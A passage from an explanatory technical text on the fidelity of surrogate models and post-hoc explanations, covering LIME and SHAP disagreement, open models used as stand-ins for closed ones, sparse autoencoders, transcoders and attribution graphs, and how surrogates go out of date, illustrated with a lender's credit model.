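$$\Delta_f(x,i)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),\qquad \Delta_g(x,i)=g(x)-g(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part i, and then computes the squared correlation r² between the two lists of changes. This is a real intervention, and it would expose the lender's chart. But a correlation ignores scale, so a surrogate that reacted half as strongly as f to everything would still score 1. Squaring it hides direction as well, and a surrogate that always moved the opposite way would also score 1. Removing one part at a time can miss inputs that back each other up, too. If f refused anyone for whom *either* debt figure exceeded 40%, removing one figure would change nothing, because the other would still trigger the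 refusal. Debt would then seem not to matter to f at all.

Removal also creates unnatural inputs. A loan model needs a value in every field, so removing an applicant's credit history means replacing it with a stand-in, such as the average. A 19-year-old may end up with a 15-year credit history. In a text, deleting a sentence can leave a "she" that refers to nobody. When two models produce different outputs for such an input, they may differ only in how they handle unnatural inputs.

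Even for a single primary model, the sampling procedure can change the stated reasons while barely changing the fit. Burger trained ten random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on different splits of census data and fitted LIME surrogates for 25 people per forest, 250 in all. Burger then kept each person's forest fixed and varied how the software drew samples around that person. Drawing a fresh sample in the same way changed the top-ranked feature for 8.0% of people. Shuffling every column, which breaks the relationships between inputs, changed it for 20.4%. The surrogates' average squared difference from the forests on real neighbouring records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. So about a fifth of these people could receive either of two explanations that fit the same forest about equally well but give different main reasons. Burger points out that neither has to be wrong, because linear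 fits to a curved function can describe different aspects of it.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats low attribution agreement as evidence that two models produce their outputs for different reasons, but not as proof that their causal mechanisms differ.

### Simple and complex models give different reasons

A surrogate is usually a different kind of model from the one it imitates, such as a linear formula standing in for an ensemble of trees, and this seems to make disagreement about reasons more likely. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept the test cases on which all five gave the same label, and compared their SHAP rankings. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two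 tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. A tree-based model and the logistic regression differed on at least one of the top three features 87.6% of the time. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated likely to reoffend, the top feature was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

The formula for a linear model's SHAP values suggests why. The attribution for input j is

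$$\varphi_j(x)=w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on that input. The values of the other inputs do not appear in it. If f penalises a high debt ratio heavily for people in new jobs and hardly at all for people in old ones, a linear surrogate still gives the same attribution to everyone with the same debt ratio. It may reach the right decision for most of them anyway.

These figures are probably at the high end for a carefully fitted surrogate, because Thackshanaramana trained all the models on the data, not on each other's outputs, and required them to match only on labels, not on probabilities. The results also depend on the attribution method. On five of the datasets, the difference between the two kinds of pair was 0.26 with SHAP but 0.08 with LIME.

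*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) is closer to the lender's situation because it compares several surrogates fitted to the same original, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The SHAP explanations differed so much between surrogates that, in most cases, they described the surrogate rather than the simulation. Surrogates that predicted the simulation poorly also tended to explain it poorly, so output fidelity still helped rule out the worst ones.

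### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

Companies often sell access to a language model without releasing its weights, the numbers that define it. Without the weights, outside researchers can't build a replacement model, so they study an open model and hope the findings carry over. The open model acts as a surrogate, although nobody fitted it to the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They treated five small Llama and Qwen models as open and reached the other six, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, only through an API. They had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, which don't give users any probabilities.

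Their main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of passages with a true-or-false question about each. For every prompt x they computed the log-odds of the two answers,

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)$$

This quantity is available from outside and also has a simple meaning inside the model. A language model ends its computation with a list of numbers z, and the log-probability of each possible next token t (a word or part of one) is $z\cdot u_t - C$. Here $u_t$ is a fixed list of numbers for that token, and C depends on every token in the vocabulary. An outsider sees the probabilities of only the likeliest tokens and can't work out C, but C cancels in the subtraction:

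$$\ell(x)=z\cdot(u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{false}})=z\cdot v$$

The log-odds therefore measure how far the model's final internal state points towards "true" and away from "false". The identity is approximate because the researchers also counted spelling variants such as "True" and "TRUE". If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, the log-odds change by $\Delta\ell=\Delta z\cdot v$, and the researchers used this change as the sentence's attribution.

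They compared models at four levels, mostly using r²:

- *Prediction fidelity* compares the log-odds of the two models across prompts.
- *Attribution fidelity* compares the changes in log-odds when the researchers delete the same sentence from both models' prompts.
- *Mechanistic fidelity* compares internal signals, such as attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier token. It requires access to the internals of both models.
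- *Cross-level fidelity* measures how well the surrogate's internal signals predict the other model's attributions. It requires access only to the surrogate's internals.

On BoolQ, the median r² over all 55 pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair, and in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven evaluation settings, which included three other benchmarks. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² for attributions on BoolQ fell to 0.168.

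Part of the 0.451 does not depend on the content of the passage. Deleting the question moves most models away from whatever answer they gave, and this alone produces some correlation. The researchers estimated its size by shuffling attributions among segments with the same role and position, taken from prompts that matched in correct answer and in each model's answer. After shuffling, r² was 0.175. On passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models share some sensitivity to what the sentences say. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the remaining disagreement, since repeated runs showed that it would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair.

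Unnatural inputs are a more serious worry, and Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that deletions may have side effects. But they also tried an intervention that leaves the text intact. On a benchmark about whether one statement follows from another, they reworded the standing instructions and compared how far each model's log-odds shifted. The mean r² between models was 0.48 for predictions and 0.09 for the shifts. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from the same company, it was 0.84 and about 0.10. Low agreement is therefore not just an artefact of deleting sentences.

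### Similar internals, different attributions

The internal signals that agreed best between models were poor guides to which sentences mattered. The figures below are median r² values on BoolQ.

| Internal signal | Agreement between open models | How well it predicts another model's attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| Size of the internal change Δz | 0.843 | 0.108 |
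| Alignment of Δz with v | 0.201 | 0.257 |

Deleting a sentence shifts a model's internal state by Δz. The sentence's attribution depends on both the size of Δz and its alignment with v, the direction that separates "true" from "false". Across models, the shifts were similar in size but aligned differently with v. Even if two models had nearly identical attention, a researcher could tell almost nothing from it about whether a given sentence pushed either model towards "true" or "false", so it would not show that the models work the same way.

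However, attention tracks the attributions better than 0.002 suggests. Attributions can be negative but attention cannot, so attention could track how much a sentence matters without tracking the direction of its effect. Average attention had an r² of 0.20 with the absolute size of the attributions, or 0.14 on passage sentences alone. The 0.108 for the size of Δz already ignores signs, and it rises to 0.425 on passage sentences. The overall figure is lower because deleting part of the instructions changes the internal state a great deal but the answer very little.

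### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes partly from pooling prompts whose correct answer is "true" with prompts whose correct answer is "false". Most of the models give high log-odds on the first group and low log-odds on the second, so plotting one model's log-odds against another's produces two clusters, and the distance between the clusters raises the correlation. Two models can therefore score well on prediction fidelity just by both answering correctly. Attributions don't get this boost, because computing them subtracts one log-odds value from another, which removes the offset between "true" and "false" prompts.

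Chlenski and colleagues recomputed both measures with the correct answer held fixed:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction r² | Attribution r² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows or disappears in the second and third rows and reverses in the last two. The reversal is hard to interpret, because keeping only prompts that both models get right confines the log-odds to one side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Still, the table rules out a general law that models' predictions agree more than their attributions. The better-supported finding is that attribution agreement was only moderate, around 0.4 to 0.6 in every row. High prediction fidelity does not guarantee stronger attribution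 agreement than this. However, it is a good way to choose between surrogates, because its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

Agreement also varies between prompts in a way that averages obscure and a user of a surrogate could exploit. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. In the other two-thirds, Qwen and GPT-4o matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where the models were likely to match.

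Most of the good cases were prompts that Qwen answered "true". A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false one may depend on something the passage never mentions, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. Qwen was also a poor guide to mistakes it did not share, which an outside auditor would probably care about most. When one of the six API models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even in Qwen's best third.

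### When a faithful explanation rules nothing out

Even if a surrogate passed all these tests and its attributions for an applicant were identical to f's, the applicant might still learn nothing about how f treats anyone else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that this happens for several popular methods when f can be arbitrarily complex.

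Their definition starts from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the reader thinks f could be, such as all decision trees. Once she knows the output at her own input $x_0$, she can discard every function that gives a different output there, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Once she has the explanation, she can also discard functions that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a random sample S of n other inputs and list every pattern of outputs that the remaining functions could produce on it. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that it shortens this list:

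$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

An explanation can be faithful and still fail this test completely. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that repeats the output. If the lender tells an applicant that f gave her a 14% chance of default because f gave her a 14% chance of default, the statement is true of f but rules out nothing she hadn't already ruled out.

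Their main result is that more serious explanations are in the same position when $\mathcal{F}$ is rich enough. The result covers gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule such as "f refuses people with a missed payment and a debt ratio above 40%", together with the share of matching inputs for which it holds. A counterfactual is an altered input that would get a different decision.

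| Explanation | Uninformative if f may be | Informative if f is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

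The proof for gradients starts with any function that gives the right output at $x_0$ and any finite sample of other inputs. Almost surely, none of these inputs coincides with $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. We can bend the function inside that ball until it has the reported gradient at $x_0$. The new function fits the explanation and has the same outputs on the whole sample. Every pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it. The argument fails if gradients can change only slowly, because the bend then has to extend further and may reach some of the sample.

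Two kinds of explanation remain informative even when f may be a tree of any depth. An anchor with no exceptions guarantees the label throughout a region, and so does a counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest one, since every closer input must get the original decision. In practice, software finds counterfactuals by heuristic search and can't guarantee that they are the nearest. Collecting more explanations from the uninformative methods doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

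The lender's two debt figures illustrate a related result from Günther and colleagues about functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. SHAP is normally informative for these functions, but it becomes uninformative if two inputs are always equal in the data (provided that the functions average zero). SHAP values depend partly on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as one applicant's bureau figure with another's form figure. The function can take any values on those combinations, so it can produce almost any attributions without changing its output for any real applicant.

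These theorems assume that a reader learns something from an explanation only if it lets her rule something out with certainty. An anchor is in effect a local surrogate with one rule, and its fidelity is the stated share of the inputs it covers that get the same decision. Under the theorem, an anchor with 95% fidelity is uninformative for deep trees, because any finite set of applicants might all be exceptions. But a person drawn at random from those it covers still has a 95% chance of getting the stated decision, which is useful to know. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also don't consider which functions training is likely to produce, and a model fitted to real loans is unlikely to contain a bend placed exactly around one applicant.

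Most of the theorems also require inputs that vary continuously, and the argument for SHAP assumes that randomly drawn people never share an exact value with the applicant. People in real loan records often share values, such as age in years or whether they have missed a payment. The results cover only tabular data, so they don't apply directly to the language models in the Meta study. The positive results also don't show that an explanation is useful, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts f only in a tiny region.

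As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest adding information to the explanation about how complex or how stable f is. A lender could truthfully add that f is a tree with three levels if it were one, but not if f were an ensemble of several hundred deep trees. In the abstract for a talk at a machine learning conference in December 2026, von Luxburg, one of the team, proposes attaching concrete, valid interpretations to explanations and questions whether after-the-fact explanations of complex models can meet legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act (NeurIPS, 2026).

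## Surrogates for the internal computation of language models

Researchers who have a language model's weights can fit surrogates to its internal steps as well as its answers. A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, that the model updates layer by layer. In every layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activations separately.

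A single neuron in the MLP often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. This makes it hard to understand the MLP's computation by labelling its neurons one at a time. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attempts to get around this problem.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h at one layer, converts them into a much longer list a that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds h from that list:

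$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of a is a *feature*, and σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training chooses the weights W and offsets b that minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\,S(a)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The penalty S(a) grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the k most active features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

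The usual measure of reconstruction is *variance explained*, the R-squared from earlier applied to lists of numbers. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained. Variance explained treats errors in all directions alike, although later layers may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. Its value also depends on the baseline. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports errors below 30% of the size of the original outputs, but gives only 0.6 as a lower bound for variance explained. Both figures can be correct if the outputs contain a large constant part, which is easy to reproduce and which variance explained leaves out.

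A more direct test is to put $\hat h$ in place of h, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the predictions with the original ones. Three measures are common:

- *Loss recovered* is based on the model's loss, the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the tokens that actually came next. If L is the original loss, $L_{\text{sub}}$ the loss after substitution and $L_{\text{base}}$ the loss of a crude baseline, it equals $(L_{\text{base}}-L_{\text{sub}})/(L_{\text{base}}-L)$.
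- *KL divergence* compares the two sets of next-token probabilities directly.
- *Top-token agreement* is the share of positions at which both versions rank the same token first.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ran this test on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Each autoencoder had 131,072 features, of which they kept the 64 largest. The model's original loss was 5.29 bits. The loss-recovered column below follows from their losses if the baseline is a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which has a loss of 16.97 bits.

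| Layer of substitution | Loss after substitution (bits) | Loss recovered | KL divergence (bits) | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 11% | 12.05 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 41% | 7.70 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 71% | 3.87 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 78% | 3.06 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 92% | 1.11 | 67.0% |

At layer 30 the autoencoder recovers 92% of the loss, yet the model's most likely next token changes at one position in three. The loss recovered is high partly because the baseline is so poor. The measure also scores the original model and the substituted version against the actual text, so a substitution that made predictions worse at some positions and better at others could still score 100%. KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing the two versions' predictions directly, but a few positions with very large divergences can dominate the average. Top-token agreement,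 like agreement on the lender's decisions, ignores the probabilities behind the choice.

The autoencoders may perform better in normal use, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal imposed the limit of 64 features at test time, regardless of the rule each autoencoder was trained with.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a bound that uses the autoencoder to certify the original model's loss on new text. They first run the autoencoder on a calibration set and record every feature that appears. If M is the original model and $M_{\text{SAE}}$ is the version with the autoencoder inserted and restricted to the recorded features, then

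$$R(M)\le R(M_{\text{SAE}})+\varepsilon+\Delta\,\eta$$

R is the expected loss, ε is the average gap between the original loss and the loss after substitution, and η is the chance that a new text needs a feature absent from the calibration set. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 16.97 bits for Llama. Mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess before computing the loss keeps Δ finite. At layer 30 the three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits, which add up to 7.17. An allowance for having tested only 10,000 sequences raises the bound to 7.92.

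Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the model's loss directly gives a tighter bound than using the autoencoder, 5.50 bits on the same number of sequences. They use the certificate to test the autoencoder, which passes if the certificate's bound is below 16.97 bits, the loss from uniform guessing. The bound stays above that level at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 however much text they test, but can fall below it at layer 20 and the later layers they tried.

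This test is easy to pass. The loss after substitution already includes the autoencoder's distortion, and ε adds it again, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the distortion. If η were negligible, an autoencoder could pass while adding about 5.8 bits to the loss, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by more than 50. The layer 20 autoencoder passes even though it changes the model's top token almost two-thirds of the time.

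The separate terms are more informative than the pass mark because they show where a failure comes from. With a calibration set of 280,000 tokens, about 25% of test sequences at layer 30 needed an unrecorded feature. With 2.24 million tokens, 0.3% did, and the bound fell from 12.05 to 7.92 bits while the distortion hardly changed. The terms don't cover what the features mean or whether they cause anything, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal exclude from their definition of faithfulness.

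### How early errors grow

An autoencoder at an early layer could do badly because it reconstructs the activations poorly or because later layers magnify small errors. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fed both h and $\hat h$ through the next few layers of Llama and measured the KL divergence after each one. At layers 4 and 8, the reconstruction was already noticeably off, and the divergence grew sharply within one or two layers, exceeding 11 bits by the end. At layers 24, 28 and 30, the divergence started small and stayed almost flat. Both causes therefore contributed, since the initial divergences would have been similar if only the number of remaining layers mattered.

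On one prompt, the model had to complete an argument that a violinist called Mira is "not completely silent". Its top prediction was an exclamation mark with the layer 12 autoencoder in place, but with the layer 24 autoencoder it was "silent", as it was for the original model. But early layers are not always harder. In GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, the choice of layer made little difference to the certificate.

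### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present at a layer, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the current method at Anthropic. They use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $y^\ell$ is the MLP output at layer ℓ and $a^{\ell'}$ the features computed at layer ℓ′, the reconstruction is

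$$\hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\bigl(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\bigr)$$

where $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ collects everything that feature i writes to any layer. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features without charging much more for strong ones.

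Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. On average 88 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they used 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction, while leaving attention in place, gives a *replacement model*. The 18-layer model and its replacement agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement could be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. An error of 11.5% can cause this much disagreement because errors compound. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations altered by its own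 earlier errors.

### Error nodes

To explain a particular answer, a researcher wants a model that actually gives that answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at the values they had in the original run. Then they add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce back into each MLP output, as a fixed quantity called an *error node*:

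$$y^\ell=\hat y^\ell+e^\ell$$

Suppose an MLP's output for one token is (4, −1, 2). One active feature contributes (3, 0, 1) and another contributes (0.5, −1, 0), so the reconstruction is (3.5, −1, 1). The error node is the difference, (0.5, 0, 1), and adding it to the reconstruction gives (4, −1, 2). If researchers do this at every layer and token, the local replacement model's output is identical to the original model's.

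But the result would be the same even if the transcoder were useless. With no active features, the reconstruction would be (0, 0, 0) and the error node would be (4, −1, 2), so the sum would still be correct. The match on that prompt is guaranteed by construction, so it does not show that the features explain anything.

The example also shows that a good reconstruction can miss much of what determines the model's answer. The squared length of the error is 1.25, against 21 for the full output, so the features account for 94% of the squared length. But if the model's preference for the right answer depended only on the third number, half of that preference would come from the error node.

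*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacement models for four Qwen-3 models matched the original's top token on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, with a KL divergence below 0.003. However, the replacement models it describes include an error term for each prompt. If those terms were active during the test, high agreement would be little evidence about the features. The prompts were also unusual because they stopped partway through a fixed format, and for some tasks only four continuations were valid.

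### Attribution graphs

Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can calculate it exactly within the local replacement model. An *attribution graph* maps these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output. The edge from feature s to feature t has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the connection. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace an effect back past them.

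In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

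Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\hat A$ is the resulting table of weights, $B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\cdots$ adds up the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length. For an output t,

$$\text{replacement}=\sum_{e}B_{t,e},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

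Here e runs over the prompt's tokens, and v runs over the features and the output, which has a weight of 1. $f_v$ is the share of v's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The *completeness score* is the average of $f_v$, with more weight on influential nodes.

Imagine a graph in which the output gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from an error node. Feature B gets 75% from feature A and 25% from another error node, and feature A gets all its input from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The influence weights are 1 for the output, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for A, so completeness is

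$$\frac{1\times0.80+0.80\times0.75+0.60\times1}{1+0.80+0.60}\approx0.83$$

Completeness gives partial credit, so it can be high even when a researcher often cannot follow an explanation all the way back. In a chain of five nodes that each get 90% of their input from explained sources, completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

Shorter paths raise the replacement score. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. A cross-layer feature can shorten a path by replacing similar features in several layers, but if the original model computes in several steps, the shorter path misdescribes it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other across layers, an interaction that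 the cross-layer graph does not show.

Neither score measures the computation that determines where the model attends. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Other failures are easier to see in the graph. When a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and researchers could not trace why the model refused.

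### Scores in 2026

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. It reports that transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain 70 to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. The Llama transcoder had 65,536 features per layer, and the number active at once fell below 100 during training.

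*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Each design has 32,768 features per layer, but they differ in how they choose which features are active. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all 36 layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens during training, then uses fixed thresholds afterwards.

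| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes around error nodes. A replacement score therefore means little without the sparsity setting. Reconstruction also differed widely between layers, which the averages don't show. Per-Layer TopK left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, but less than 4% in the last layer.

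Scores from different studies are hard to compare, and CLT-Forge's higher scores may partly reflect smaller models and different prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds graphs for whole conversations, reports that both scores rise as conversations get longer, for reasons that remain unclear. Zhuo and colleagues, like Ameisen and colleagues, tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly, so their scores don't measure how well the features explain a model's mistakes.

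### Better reconstruction can leave the predictions no closer

Researchers train transcoders mainly for accurate reconstruction, hoping that accurate predictions will follow. Draye and colleagues call reconstruction error a proxy for the replacement score, and found that training directly on the score was unstable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that using this proxy to compare methods can favor the wrong one.

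They replaced transcoders with the language model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each MLP and passing the result through one trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, this gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but left much more variance unexplained. Adding further trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, since the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence. On the replacement score, one family of transcoders did better than the neurons and another did not.

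Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to tiny input changes by computing the Jacobian of each, a table of the rates at which every output number changes with every input number. On a scale where 1 means that the two tables are proportional, the similarity was about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from transcoder features that closely copied a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs without responding to the same input changes.

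Ameisen and colleagues tested larger changes by altering features in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature from the original model. The graphs are a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps, but researchers still have to test each one on the original model.

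The features can also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 32,000 features, roughly 30% had a close match in the other transcoder, and with a million features only about 2% did. Most of the matched features in the smaller pair were copies of neurons. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in sparse autoencoders. For GPT-2 Small, 52% to 54% of features recurred, but for Llama 3.1 8B only 9% to 11% did. Recurrence also varied with the training text. For one model, it was 29% when the autoencoders learned from text the model had written and 13% when they learned from a collection of instructions. Two research groups could therefore train equally accurate surrogates for the same language model and explain the same answer with largely different features.

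## How a surrogate goes out of date

A surrogate that matched its model well when first fitted can later become *stale*, meaning that it describes an earlier version of the model or was fitted to inputs that no longer resemble current ones. A change in the primary model f, the surrogate g or the mix of inputs can lower fidelity. If the surrogate imitates decisions, a change in the rule that turns f's output into a decision can also lower it, and this rule is often in software outside f.

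### Four causes of divergence

The most obvious cause is a change in f. Suppose the lender retrains f every quarter on recent repayments, and one quarter the new f puts less weight on missed payments and more on rent. The chart on the wall is still based on missed payments. If the lender rents its model from a supplier, it may not know about the change, because the supplier can replace the model without altering how the lender's software calls it. Language models also change through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of texts, and through edits that adjust some weights to alter a single fact. LIME is less exposed to these changes because it queries the current f whenever it explains a decision. But an explanation already in a customer's file may not reflect how f would treat her today.

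The mix of inputs can also change while f and g stay the same. Suppose the chart agrees with f on 96% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, overall agreement is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 75%, or about 95%. The lender then advertises to delivery drivers, the self-employed share rises to 40%, and agreement falls to 87.6%. The chart always matched f poorly for self-employed applicants, but few of them used to apply. *Refitting* the chart (fitting it again to the current f) could help even though f has not changed, because the analyst could use more of the eight leaves to describe self-employed applicants.

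Sometimes g changes while f stays the same. An analyst might rerun her fitting script with a different sample of applications, a different random seed or a newer version of a software library. Several trees can imitate f about equally well when its inputs are correlated, so the new tree might split on credit cards where the old one split on missed payments. Agreement with f could stay at 95%, but two people whom f refused on the same grounds a week apart would get different reasons. This problem arises every time someone builds a local surrogate, as Burger's repeated sampling with LIME showed.

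Finally, the lender can change how it uses f's output. If it raises its cut-off for the 10,000 applications in the earlier test from a 10% chance of default to 12%, it will accept 200 of the 1,000 applicants it used to refuse, because their probabilities fall between the two cut-offs. The chart will still refuse 140 of them.

| | Cut-off at 10% | Cut-off at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the lender refuses | 1,000 | 800 |
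| Applicants the chart refuses | 900 | 900 |
| Applicants the chart refuses and the lender approves | 200 | 340 |
| Agreement | 95.0% | 94.2% |

None of f's probabilities change, so anyone monitoring them would see nothing unusual. Overall agreement falls by less than a point, but the share of the chart's refusals that are wrong rises from 22% to 38%. The same can happen to any surrogate fitted to labels if the operator moves a classifier's threshold from, say, 0.5 to 0.6. A surrogate fitted to probabilities is safer, because the operator can apply the new threshold to its output too.

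### Old explanations of a fraud detector

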